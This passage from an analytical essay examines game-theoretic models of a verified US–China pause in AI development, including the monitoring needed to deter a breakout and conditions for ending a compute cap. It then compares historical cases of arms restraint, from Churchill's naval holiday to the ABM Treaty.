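In the main example, each country gets 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race, 3.2 if it breaks out and the other does not respond, and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Gan derives the payoffs by valuing survival at 1 and strategic control at 4, with control split equally unless one country breaks out unanswered. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Pausing lowers a country's payoff by 0.2, so each country gets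 (1 − 0.1) × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 from a mutual pause.

The leader proposes a monitoring intensity, m, the rate (in findings per month) at which inspectors would expose a breakout. If the follower refuses, both race. If it accepts, monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27m, and each then decides whether to pause or advance in secret. If inspectors expose a breakout within the response window, the other country restarts its programme and both get the racing payoff of 1.0. The threat to restart is credible because racing late yields 1.0, while continuing to wait yields only 0.6.

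If the chance of detection is p, a breakout is worth 3.2(1 − p) + 1.0p. This equals the 2.5 from an honest pause when p is 0.7/2.2, or about 32%. So inspectors can deter a breakout even if they would miss two out of three. With a response window of w months, reaching 32% requires

m ≥ ln(2.2/1.5)/w = 0.383/w.

Here 2.2 is the gain from an unanswered breakout and 1.5 the gain from a mutual pause, both relative to a race. Gan calls the 0.383 the temptation to break out. At the start of the pause, the follower's catch-up time gives a window of 12 months, so m must be at least 0.0319, which means that inspectors must take at most 31 months on average to expose a breakout.

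Neither country will spend more on monitoring than the 1.5 it gains from the pause, so 27m can be at most 1.5 and m also has an upper bound of 0.0556. The two bounds meet when the window is 6.89 months. If the window is shorter, enough monitoring to deter a breakout costs more than the pause is worth.

This protection is weak because it relies on the rival making the same calculation. If the rival broke out anyway, it would still succeed 68% of the time. To expose nine breakouts in ten within 12 months, m would have to be about 0.19, six times the level that deters a breakout. That would cost each country 5.2, more than three times what it gains from the pause.

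### Why the agreement weakens as compute grows

During the pause neither country improves its models, but both keep installing chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that, because of diminishing returns, the capacity to do research doubles every year. A follower that breaks out after two years is exactly as far behind as it was on the first day, but it has four times the research capacity and catches up sooner. If the leader needs no time to restart, the follower's catch-up time is the leader's window for responding:

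| Months into the pause | Catch-up time (months) | Monitoring needed (findings per month) | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.638 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.491 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.299 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.044 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.699 |

Racing yields 1.0, so the pause is barely worthwhile at month 18 and no longer worthwhile by month 24. The change comes at month 18.9, when catch-up time falls to the critical 6.89 months. Inspectors could still deter a breakout after that, but the countries would not pay for them. The visible gap between the two countries' best models would stay the same throughout.

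A detection standard that both countries fix at the start goes out of date for the same reason. Suppose inspectors need ten months to expose a breakout. If the follower breaks out on the first day of the pause, the inspectors will find out two months before it overtakes the leader, but if it breaks out at month 12, it will already have been ahead for more than a month when they find out.

### What moves the date

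Gan varies the assumptions one at a time:

| Change to the main example | Last month in which the pause is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The leader expects 55% of the control in a race | 10.8 |
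| The follower's own research runs at 27% of the leader's speed, up from 13% | 8.0 |
| The follower has the leader's compute and no diffusion, and is still six months behind | Never |

At half the monitoring cost, the agreement still holds at month 31.8. Gan's pause is scheduled to end after 36 months, and a follower that broke out after month 31.8 could not catch up before the restart, so the game no longer applies from that month.

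Matched safety research helps because the follower otherwise learns about safety at half the leader's rate. In the simulation, matching cuts the risk of catastrophe during a 36-month mutual pause by 32%. Gan applies the same cut to the game's 10% risk, lowering it to 6.8% and raising the payoff from pausing to 2.6. This makes a breakout less tempting and monitoring more valuable, so the critical window falls to 5.44 months.

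The row with the faster follower may be closer to the real case than the main example. In the calibration, the follower's own research only matches what the leader could do with 1.7% of its compute. IFP estimates a 16-fold American advantage in compute, which would put the figure nearer 6%. Gan assumes that quadrupling compute doubles research speed, so a follower with a sixteenth of the leader's compute would work at a quarter of its speed, if it used its chips equally well. That is close to the 27% at which the pause lasts only until month 8.

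### How far to trust the dates

Gan calls the numbers an illustrative scenario and says that the values placed on survival and control are not based on evidence. The conclusion is sensitive to the assumed risks. The scenario behind the calibration is much more dangerous than the game, with an 80% chance of catastrophe if both countries race from the start. If the game uses that scenario's risks, the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to a breakout, so its threat to restart is not credible and no amount of monitoring deters a breakout. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race survivable, but the agreement is supportable only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. In a milder scenario, where an unpaced programme carries a 25% risk, a pause is worth so little that the agreement stops being supportable almost immediately, at month 0.1.

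The game also assumes that a country loses its strategic position as soon as the other overtakes it. In the simulation, a follower that breaks out on the first day overtakes a leader that waits the full 36 months, but the leader restarts and still finishes first. The breakout therefore helps the follower only if it can make use of a temporary lead. If what matters is who finishes first, a breakout threatens the leader much less than it does in the game.

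Even when a pause can be sustained, racing remains an equilibrium. If each country expects the other to cheat, both will cheat, even with inspectors in place. Inspectors in the model also never raise false alarms, whereas an agreement between suspicious governments would have to survive some. However, Gan notes that repeated renewals might make cooperation easier.

For AI, the game's most serious omission is probably the security risk of transparency, which Coe and Vaynman's work exposes and Gan acknowledges. Suppose a leader worried about its weights refuses any monitoring above 0.04 findings per month, a number invented for illustration. Deterring a breakout then takes a window of at least 9.6 months, which the agreement loses at some point between months 6 and 12. Cheaper inspectors would not help, because the leader objects to what they might learn.

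### How a pause should end

In Gan's simulation, longer pauses are safer as long as both countries comply and continue safety research. The chance of catastrophe is 80% in a race, 27% with a 12-month mutual pause and 7% with a 24-month one. But the benefit depends heavily on what the countries do after the pause. These figures assume that once one country reaches the final level of capability, the other's programme is no longer a danger. If the other country instead carries on to the same level, the chance of catastrophe after a 24-month pause is 79%.

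Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that much safety research is useful only if someone can stop AI development. Testing a model for dangerous capabilities achieves little if nobody can halt its development or release after a bad result. On this view, a pause should last until safety research can handle the next level of capability, and governments should keep the ability to stop again. Such a condition for ending a pause is hard to write into a treaty. None of the eight treaties that Finke surveys, on subjects from warships to the ozone layer, specifies when its purpose would be achieved and the treaty would end. Instead, they mostly set out how a dissatisfied member can leave.

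Finke looks for conditions under which signatories would raise a cap on training compute, and grades them on how well they track the real risk, how easily everyone can verify them, how much sovereignty they leave and whether they have worked before. A fixed end date is easy to verify but doesn't depend on whether AI has become safe. A period without AI accidents is also easy to measure, but someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause an accident. A council of experts could judge the risk directly, though governments might not accept its verdict. Finke also considers waiting for a single global AI project, but if the condition named a state that had to join, that state could keep the cap in force by staying out.

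He recommends postponing the choice. The cap would apply for five years, while a new organization worked out conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. The signatories would then accept those conditions, extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Governments might find this easier to sign because they would not have to settle in advance what counts as safe. But a government that wanted to race could reject every proposal in the fifth year and wait for the treaty to lapse.

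Five years is also far longer than Gan's main example can support. Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a verified pause between the United States and China, would last as long. Gan's pause is only loosely comparable to Finke's treaty, because it freezes models while Finke's cap lets them keep improving. Gan suggests tightening the detection standard as the pause goes on or scheduling an earlier restart. Restarting is also risky, because the chips that both countries installed during the pause would let them move through the later stages faster than before. The four months' notice of withdrawal in Finke's treaty would not help against a breakout either, since a government cheating in secret would not give notice.

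An agreement may also depend on threats outside its text, and these can weaken with time. Gan credits Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum with the point that technological advances can make deterrence temporary, and proposes the shrinking response window as a physical measure of this. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe how AI could erode nuclear deterrence, for instance by helping one side locate the other's submarines and missiles or disable its command systems. A state that could no longer count on its ability to retaliate would be less able to deter a breakout. This could happen under Finke's cap even if every signatory kept to the limit, because the models would still be improving.

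## Historical requests made without inspection

Gan's pause depends on inspectors, but governments and scientists have several times asked rivals for restraint without proposing inspections. Some refused outright, others held back for decades, and one signed a treaty while secretly expanding the programme it had promised to give up.

### Churchill's naval holiday

On 18 March 1912 Winston Churchill, the minister responsible for the British navy, told the House of Commons that he expected Germany to build three large warships in 1913 and Britain to build five in reply. If Germany built none, he said, Britain would build none either. Hansard's *Navy Estimates, 1912-13* (1912) records that he wanted no negotiation, because Britain would make its cuts as soon as the German ones were apparent. Compliance would have been easy to check, because Germany announced its building programme years ahead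 and a battleship took nearly three years to build.

Germany gave no official answer. Maurer (2014) recounts that the Kaiser sent Churchill a courteous message saying a naval holiday was possible only between allies, but privately called Churchill's speech arrogant. By July Churchill was asking Parliament for more money, and he blamed a new German Navy Law (Hansard, *Additional Number of Men and Boys*).

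He repeated the idea on 26 March 1913, this time addressing every naval power. In Hansard's *Mr. Churchill's Statement* he concedes that pressing Germany through diplomats to build nothing that year would only bring a refusal and recriminations. The German government privately told London that it did not welcome further public mention of the subject. At Manchester on 18 October, Churchill made a third offer, to delay four British ships by twelve months if Germany delayed two. The Spectator (1913) reported that this would save Britain £12 million and Germany £6 million over three years. In February 1914 Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the German naval programme, rejected this too, saying that he knew of the proposal only from the newspapers and that Germany would turn down a formal one.

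A naval holiday would have preserved Britain's lead, but the ratio of ships doesn't fully explain Germany's refusal. Churchill's standard was 16 British dreadnoughts, the newest type of battleship, for every 10 German ones, which would have given Germany 62.5% of Britain's dreadnought strength. The German plan aimed at two-thirds, according to Dirk Bönker's *The Making of a Naval Race* in 1914-1918-online. Germany wanted a political agreement in return for naval limits. *The Naval Question in Anglo-German Relations, 1912–1914* (Langhorne, 1971) describes the German aim as unconditional British neutrality, which even a Liberal cabinet could not give.

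Domestic politics also hindered agreement. Tirpitz feared that the offer would appeal to the German parliament, where the largest party opposed naval increases, and Maurer thinks Tirpitz would have resigned rather than accept it. A British attaché reported in November 1913 that the German government might have liked the savings, but that repeating the offer helped the navy's supporters. Churchill had to get a large naval budget past Liberals who disliked it, and being seen to seek a limit helped him do so.

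Bönker therefore calls the talk of naval holidays strictly propaganda. Maurer thinks Churchill was sincere. In May 1914 Churchill drew up an agenda for a meeting with Tirpitz at Kiel that included mutual inspections, which he had little need to propose if he only wanted propaganda. But he also told colleagues that he did not expect an agreement on the holiday. The foreign secretary and the prime minister stopped him from going to Kiel.

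The offers did not slow Germany down, and they did Britain little harm because Britain never stopped building. Bönker counts 45 British dreadnoughts and battle cruisers in service or under construction when the First World War began, against 26 German ones.

### Keeping quiet about fission

In early 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, feared that the recently discovered fission of uranium could sustain a chain reaction and make an atomic bomb possible. To slow Germany down without approaching it directly, he asked competing laboratories in friendly countries to withhold their results.

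On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris that American physicists were discussing whether to stop publishing. He added only that a cable might follow. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* recounts that none came for eight weeks and that Joliot's team assumed Szilard had dropped the idea. In March the French published evidence that fission releases neutrons, the particles a chain reaction needs. Physicists at Columbia University had found the same thing and were holding back their papers.

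On 31 March, a colleague of Szilard's cabled Paris with a concrete offer. Authors would still submit papers to journals to establish who had been first, but the journals would not print them until it was safe. Cooperating laboratories would exchange manuscripts. Leading British physicists promised to help, but the French declined in early April.

The French had several reasons for refusing. A news service had wrongly reported that another American group had already announced the main result. The plan seemed to come from two refugees without much standing, and losing priority might have cost the French research money. In a letter to Szilard that April, Joliot accepted an agreement in principle but said that it would have to cover every laboratory capable of the work. Nobody could have shown him that it did, because outsiders could not see a laboratory's unpublished work.

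On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility, and scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments.

A year later, nearly the same request succeeded inside the United States. Szilard withheld his own paper on reactors in February 1940. That spring George Pegram, who oversaw the Columbia group, asked Enrico Fermi to withhold a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. German scientists later wrongly concluded that carbon was unsuitable, and they never obtained enough of the alternative, heavy water. In June the physicist Gregory Breit asked journal editors to send his committee any paper on fission before printing it, and told them he expected to publish the papers eventually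 with their original dates. Within a few weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission, without government help.

Breit had two advantages over Szilard. He needed to persuade only a few editors, and he was asking while the German army was overrunning France. Ernest Lawrence, a leading physicist at Berkeley, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier.

The Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov, however, noticed that American journals had stopped carrying new papers on nuclear physics, inferred that there was a secret project, and wrote to Stalin in April 1942 to urge a Soviet one. A review of David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb in The New York Review of Books calls it unclear whether the letter alone would have made a difference, because Soviet intelligence had also obtained a British report that a bomb was feasible. Högselius and Klüppelberg's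 *Bomb Geographies* credits the intelligence reports. An archive's summary of a letter by Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet project, credits both the spies and Stalin's own scientists. The silence in the journals was probably a contributing cause of the Soviet project, but not the main one. If an AI laboratory stopped publishing, its rivals would likewise be unable to tell whether it had slowed down or gone secret.

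### Nuclear tests from 1958 to 1987

On 31 March 1958, just after finishing a series of tests, the Soviet Union became the first nuclear power to announce a halt to testing, and it invited the United States and Britain to follow. Both countries tested through the summer. On 22 August President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year from 31 October, when talks on a permanent ban would open, if the Soviet Union also refrained. Both sides hurried to finish their tests, and the Soviet Union fired two more shots on 1 and 3 November. All three countries then stopped testing for almost 34 months, without a treaty or inspectors.

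Instruments outside a country could detect nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, but they might miss small ones underground and could not detect preparations for a test. The limits on testing were also vague enough for each side to interpret in its own way. In 1960 and 1961 the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos carried out dozens of experiments with nuclear yields of less than a pound of TNT, as Thorn and Westervelt disclosed in *Hydronuclear Experiments* (1987).

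Eisenhower declared at the end of 1959 that the United States was free to resume nuclear testing, though he promised to give notice. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said his country would not test unless the West did. But according to the physicist Andrei Sakharov's memoirs, Khrushchev told his weapons scientists on 10 July 1961 that tests would restart in the autumn. The Soviet government announced this on 30 August, citing the Berlin crisis and French testing, and resumed testing on 1 September.

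The United States responded with an underground test two weeks later, but it could not begin a new series in the atmosphere until April 1962. In March 1962, President Kennedy vowed never again to offer an uninspected moratorium. He argued that a free society could not keep its best scientists waiting for an experiment that might never happen. Gan's model does not account for researchers leaving for other work, which would shrink a leader's response window even faster than Gan calculates.

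On 10 June 1963 Kennedy announced, without asking for inspections, that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. The psychologist Charles Osgood had recommended unilateral first steps of this kind in his theory of graduated conciliation. Soviet newspapers printed the speech in full, and on 2 July Khrushchev said he would accept a ban that left out underground tests. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty on 5 August, and it came into force on 10 October. It forbids tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty doesn't provide for inspectors, but none of the three countries has tested a nuclear weapon in the atmosphere since.

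Kennedy's speech may have brought the test ban treaty forward, but he gave up very little in it. The last American series of atmospheric tests had ended in November 1962, and the last Soviet one in December. Moscow had also rejected much the same partial ban when the United States and Britain proposed it in August 1962. Between that rejection and the Soviet Union's later acceptance came the Cuban missile crisis and a worsening quarrel with China, either of which could have changed Soviet interests more than the speech did.

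The treaty reduced radioactive fallout but did not stop the development of new weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union then conducted more than a thousand tests underground. Finke's cap on training compute would similarly allow AI development to continue by means the cap doesn't cover.

Mikhail Gorbachev stopped all Soviet nuclear tests, including underground ones, from 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and invited the United States to join. The Reagan administration refused. It wanted to keep testing new and existing weapons, doubted that it could verify a ban, and pointed out that the Soviet Union had just completed a series of tests. Gorbachev renewed the halt several times while the United States conducted more than 20 tests. In July 1986 he let American scientists, working with a private environmental group, place seismometers near the main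 Soviet test site. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 26 February 1987, after another American test on 3 February.

Gorbachev's request persuaded some Americans. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to suspend most American tests for a year if the Soviet Union also held off, but it dropped the measure before a summit that October. The United States stopped testing in 1992, after the Soviet Union had ceased to exist. By then it had much less reason to develop new warheads, so it is hard to credit the halt to a request made seven years earlier.

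### Weapons withdrawn and weapons renounced

On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its short-range, ground-launched missiles. It would also take tactical nuclear weapons off its surface ships and attack submarines. He asked the Soviet Union to do the same but did not wait for an answer. Gorbachev replied eight days later with similar promises, and Boris Yeltsin extended them for Russia in January 1992. These Presidential Nuclear Initiatives had no inspectors, unlike the treaty on long-range weapons that the two countries had signed in July 1991.

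Outsiders could see some results, such as the return of Soviet tactical weapons from the other republics to Russia by May 1992, but they could not count the warheads that Russia destroyed. American officials later complained that Russia had not kept every promise. Even so, the initiatives removed thousands of weapons from service faster than a treaty could have. Bush's advisers prepared his announcement in about three weeks, according to Susan Koch's case study *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991–1992* (2012).

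The circumstances were unusually favourable. Hardliners had tried to overthrow Gorbachev in August, and the Soviet Union was breaking up. Both governments had reason to collect small, scattered weapons before anyone lost control of them, and neither had much use left for shells intended for a war in Germany. Gorbachev therefore had his own reasons to act, and Bush's offer let him present the step as reciprocity. It is impossible to say how much he would have done unilaterally.

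President Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons turned out much worse. On 25 November 1969 he announced that the United States would give them up, whatever others did, and backed a British proposal for a treaty. The Soviet Union had wanted to deal with chemical and biological weapons together, but in March 1971 it accepted a separate ban on biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and came into force on 26 March 1975. The convention has no inspectors. A state that suspects a breach can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

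The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (Leitenberg and Zilinskas, 2012) documents a vast effort that lasted about two decades, much of it hidden in nominally civilian institutes. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a leak but could not prove it. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson et al., 1994) settled the question by showing that most of the victims had been downwind of the facility on a single day. A senior scientist who defected to Britain in 1989 revealed much of the programme's scale, and Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

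Nixon's 1969 renunciation of biological weapons was a weak signal of restraint. *A Farewell to Germs* (Tucker, 2002) describes how American officials doubted the weapons' military value and had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Former participants in the Soviet programme have said that they assumed the American one had continued in secret. The United States had no easy way to prove that it had stopped, because fermenters and laboratories look much the same whether they make vaccines or weapons. Nixon got a Soviet signature on the Biological Weapons Convention, but the Soviet Union expanded its own programme.

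### A pause in genetic engineering

In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten other scientists in the United States published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined from different organisms. The first would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The second would link DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause tumours, to DNA that could multiply in bacteria. Several signatories worked in the field and promised to hold off themselves. The pause lasted until February 1975, when about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced it with safety precautions graded by risk.

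Nobody inspected any laboratories, yet Berg later recalled that scientists everywhere had observed the pause. They had good reasons to. The letter left most research in the field alone and promised a meeting early the next year to reconsider the matter. The leading laboratories had stopped too, so a scientist who waited was unlikely to lose a discovery to them. Anyone who went ahead would have had trouble using the result, because academic scientists need journals to publish their work and public agencies to fund it. Materials were also scarce. Stanley Cohen, one of the signatories, supplied a widely wanted piece of bacterial DNA and had asked recipients not to use it in hazardous experiments.

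These pressures did not apply to a military laboratory that never meant to publish. The Soviet biological weapons programme took up genetic engineering in the same decade, as Leitenberg and Zilinskas describe. It may not have done any of the suspended experiments during those seven months, but Berg could not have known. The pressures apply only partly to commercial AI developers, who can use an unpublished model internally but eventually have to sell something to customers and investors.

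### The cases compared

| Case | What the asker did or offered | What outsiders could see | What the rival did | How long restraint lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval holiday, 1912–13 | Offered to cancel or delay more ships than Germany | Ships and published plans | Refused and kept building | No restraint |
| Fission results, 1939 | Held back papers and asked the French to do so | Publications only | Published | A few weeks, American side only |
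| Fission censorship, 1940 | Promised eventual publication with original dates | Missing papers | American journals complied | Until government secrecy took over |
| Test moratorium, 1958 | Offered to stop if the Soviet Union did | Most explosions, but not preparations | Stopped, then resumed suddenly | Almost 34 months |
| Atmospheric tests, 1963 | Stopped first | Explosions in the atmosphere | Signed a treaty within eight weeks | Still in force |
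| Soviet test halt, 1985 | Stopped first | Most explosions | Kept testing | Nearly 19 months, Soviet side only |
| Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991 | Began withdrawing weapons first | Some movements, few details of destruction | Made similar promises in eight days | Lasting, though Russian compliance was incomplete |
| Biological weapons, 1969 | Renounced them first | Very little | Signed a ban and secretly expanded | No Soviet restraint |
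| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Stopped certain experiments first | Publications only | Open laboratories complied | Seven months |

### Why some rivals held back

Ease of checking doesn't explain which rivals agreed. Germany refused the naval holiday even though anyone could have checked it. The Soviet Union reciprocated the 1991 withdrawals within days, although they were much harder to check. Ease of checking seems to matter more for whether restraint lasts once a rival has a reason to cheat. The ban on atmospheric tests, where a violation would be obvious, has lasted more than sixty years. The ban on biological weapons failed where cheating was easiest to hide. But being able to see a breach helps only if the rival minds the consequences. The Soviet Union broke the 1958 moratorium openly, with an explosion it had announced in advance.

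A change in the rival's interests fits more of the cases. The best evidence comes from two requests made twice with different results. Moscow rejected a partial test ban in 1962 and accepted one in 1963. American scientists resisted Szilard's plan for secrecy in 1939 and accepted Breit's in 1940. Each request hardly changed in substance, but an international crisis occurred between the two attempts. The later attempts also used better methods, however, which may partly explain their success. Kennedy made his request after a dramatic speech, and Breit went to editors instead of individual laboratories.

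The 1940 request probably had an effect beyond that of the scientists' changed interests. They were in something like an assurance game, where each had reason to keep publishing until somebody organised the others. A request could do little for Churchill, because his rival wanted either a bigger fleet or major political concessions in return for giving it up.

Domestic politics helps to explain some of the refusals. Tirpitz could block any naval deal, and Reagan could ignore a sympathetic House of Representatives. It also explains why governments keep making offers they expect to fail, since a refusal from abroad can be useful at home, as it would have been to Churchill. A rival that suspects this will discount the offer. But domestic politics cannot account for the 1963 treaty, because the same two leaders were in office when Moscow rejected the partial ban the year before.

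Requests tended to succeed when restraint required little sacrifice. Kennedy and Khrushchev could move their tests underground, Bush and Gorbachev had little further use for the weapons they withdrew, and Berg asked for a few months' delay in a small part of biology. Gorbachev failed when he asked the United States to join his test halt, which meant giving up something it valued with no substitute. Frontier training is central to what AI developers do, so a request to slow it is closer to Gorbachev's failed request than to Berg's. The main exception is Breit's censorship, under which some physicists gave up publishing important discoveries, but they did so during a war.

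### What chosen cases cannot show

These cases are famous, usually because something dramatic followed or a famous person made the request, so they are not a random sample of all requests. Suppose a similar set contained four successes and four refusals. If historians recorded half of all successes but only one in twenty refusals, those eight cases would represent 8 successes and 80 refusals, a success rate of about 9%. If the two recording rates were swapped, the same cases would imply a success rate of about 91%. These recording rates are invented, but nothing in the cases rules out either scenario.

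The cases aren't independent either. Five of the nine involve the United States and the Soviet Union, and the failure of the 1958 moratorium shaped what Kennedy was willing to offer in 1963. Adding more episodes from the same rivalry wouldn't make the rate much more reliable. Single cases are more useful for disproving sweeping claims. The atmospheric test ban shows that rivals can keep to limits without inspectors, although the Soviet biological programme shows that a signature doesn't guarantee it.

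## Historical limits negotiated between rivals

Most governments that wanted a rival to limit its weapons negotiated over how to check compliance as well as over the limits themselves. The first such negotiation over nuclear weapons began ten months after the bombing of Hiroshima and failed.

### The Baruch Plan

On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American negotiator, asked the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission to create an international authority for atomic energy. The United States was then the only country with atomic bombs. According to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), the authority would own or control every atomic activity that could endanger world security, and would license and inspect the rest. Once it was running, bomb-making would stop and the existing bombs would be disposed of.

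The Baruch Plan relied more on ownership by an international authority than on inspection, an idea that came from a group of advisers led on scientific questions by Robert Oppenheimer. A UN technical committee reported that autumn that most of the steps towards peaceful atomic energy were also steps towards a bomb, so an inspector in a national plant would have to guess what the owner intended. If only the authority could run such plants, any national plant would be a violation. Baruch added penalties for violations, which no member of the Security Council could veto.

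Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, countered with a proposal to ban atomic weapons, destroy all existing ones within three months, and only then work out how to check compliance. He also refused to give up the veto. *The Manhattan Project* summarizes the American plan as the reverse, with the United States reducing its arsenal in stages as international control took effect. Baruch's sequence would have required the Soviet Union to open itself to inspection while the United States still had bombs, whereas Gromyko's would have required the United States to disarm before anyone could inspect the Soviet Union.

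A better sequence probably wouldn't have rescued the talks. Stalin had started a crash programme in August 1945 to build a bomb. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* shows that in November 1946 he approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies, after a scientific adviser warned that Moscow seemed to oppose verification altogether. But these bodies would have sat within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb.

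The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* reports that a Soviet diplomat privately told Baruch's aide Franklin Lindsay that the Soviet Union wanted no outside interference or control. Lindsay concluded that the Soviet Union would not accept inspection even if the United States stopped producing bombs first. This was his own judgement after a single conversation, but it fits Stalin's actions at the time.

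American officials never considered concessions on the overall plan. They supplied most of the UN committee's technical information, which the Soviet representative called limited and incomplete. A trailing rival that has to judge a plan from the leader's information may well distrust what it has not been shown. The commission approved its report on 31 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet veto made the vote meaningless. The talks continued until November 1949, three months after the first Soviet nuclear test.

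### The Washington Naval Treaty

A quarter of a century earlier, three naval powers had reached an agreement within months. In July 1921, the United States first sounded out the others about a conference. When it opened in Washington on 12 November, Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes surprised the delegates by naming the ships he wanted to scrap, starting with 30 American ones. He proposed that the United States, Britain and Japan scrap a total of 66 capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers), counting those under construction, and build almost no new ones for ten years. The three signed a treaty with France and Italy on 6 February 1922. It fixed total capital-ship tonnage in the ratio 5:5:3:1.67:1.67 for the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy.

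This was a larger version of Churchill's proposed naval holiday, and it succeeded where his had failed. Hughes asked Japan, the follower, to accept 60% of British or American naval strength, slightly less than Churchill had offered Germany. In return, the United States gave up ships that would have made its navy the strongest in the world and agreed not to fortify Guam or the Philippines, which made an American attack on Japan much harder. Japan was spending about a third of its national budget on its navy, Britain was in debt from the war, and Congress was reluctant to finish the American programme. American codebreakers were also reading Japan's telegrams and knew Tokyo would settle for 60% if pressed.

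The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 had no inspectors. Navies could easily count each other's battleships, but it was harder to judge a ship's weight from a distance. The treaty limited cruisers to 10,000 tons, and when the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* put into Gibraltar for repairs in 1936, the British found that she was well over the limit. A more serious gap was that the treaty did not limit the number of cruisers, so the navies competed in building those until a second treaty in 1930. Japan no longer accepted an inferior ratio, so it gave the required two years' notice in December 1934, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936 after almost 15 years.

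### From Glassboro to the ABM Treaty

In December 1966 the United States proposed talks on limiting anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems, which shoot down incoming warheads. It argued that these systems would speed up the arms race, because each side would build more missiles to overcome the other's defences. President Lyndon Johnson pressed the point when he met the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967. He told Kosygin that he had held off authorizing full development of an American system to give the two countries time to talk, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. He asked repeatedly when and where his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, could meet Soviet officials.

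Kosygin objected that offensive weapons were the real cause of tension. *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State* records that both McNamara and Johnson replied that the talks would cover offensive weapons too. Two days later Kosygin repeated the objection, and then said that the wars in Vietnam and the Middle East had to come first. Johnson had already conceded the point about offensive weapons, so that was probably not what was holding Kosygin back. Johnson's restraint was also brief, as McNamara announced in September that the United States would build a limited defence, mainly against China.

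The Soviet position changed within a year. In June 1968 Kosygin agreed to announce talks, and Johnson announced them on 1 July. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia that August and the American election delayed the opening until November 1969. *SALT Treaties* says the Soviet Union stopped equivocating in May 1968, when it was close to parity in the number of strategic weapons. The United States had stopped at 1,054 land-based missiles in 1967, while the Soviet Union went from around 1,000 to around 1,500 during the talks. *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks* explains that the United States had been unwilling to give up its lead and the Soviet Union had refused to negotiate except as an equal.

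Moscow would have refused to admit inspectors, but spy satellites made them unnecessary. The satellites were probably essential to the treaty, but they don't explain why Kosygin stalled in 1967 and agreed in 1968, because both countries had already been flying them for years.

Both governments also lost faith in their missile defences. In August 1970, the CIA reported that the Soviet Union had cut back its plans for defending Moscow, probably because a determined attack could overwhelm the system (memorandum reproduced in Burr, 2001, *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972*). In the United States, President Nixon's Safeguard defence survived a Senate vote in August 1969 only because the vice president broke a tie. Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger valued it largely as something to trade in negotiations with the Soviet Union.

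In April 1970 the United States offered to limit each side to defending its capital against missiles. Burr suggests that Nixon and Kissinger expected a refusal, which would have helped them persuade Congress to approve more sites. The Soviet Union accepted, and the Americans then tried to back out of the offer. By this time the two sides had also swapped positions on what a treaty should cover. The Soviet Union, now catching up in offensive missiles, wanted to limit only defences, while the United States insisted on limiting offensive weapons as well. They agreed the outline in May 1971 and signed the ABM Treaty on 26 May 1972, five years and five months after the first American proposal.

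The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed the United States and the Soviet Union two defensive sites each, cut to one in 1974. According to *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, each country would check the other's compliance by satellite and other means from outside its territory, and both promised not to interfere with these checks or hide anything from them. The limits lasted 30 years, until the United States openly withdrew in June 2002, after giving six months' notice, so that it could build a national missile defence.

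### Inspectors at the factory gate

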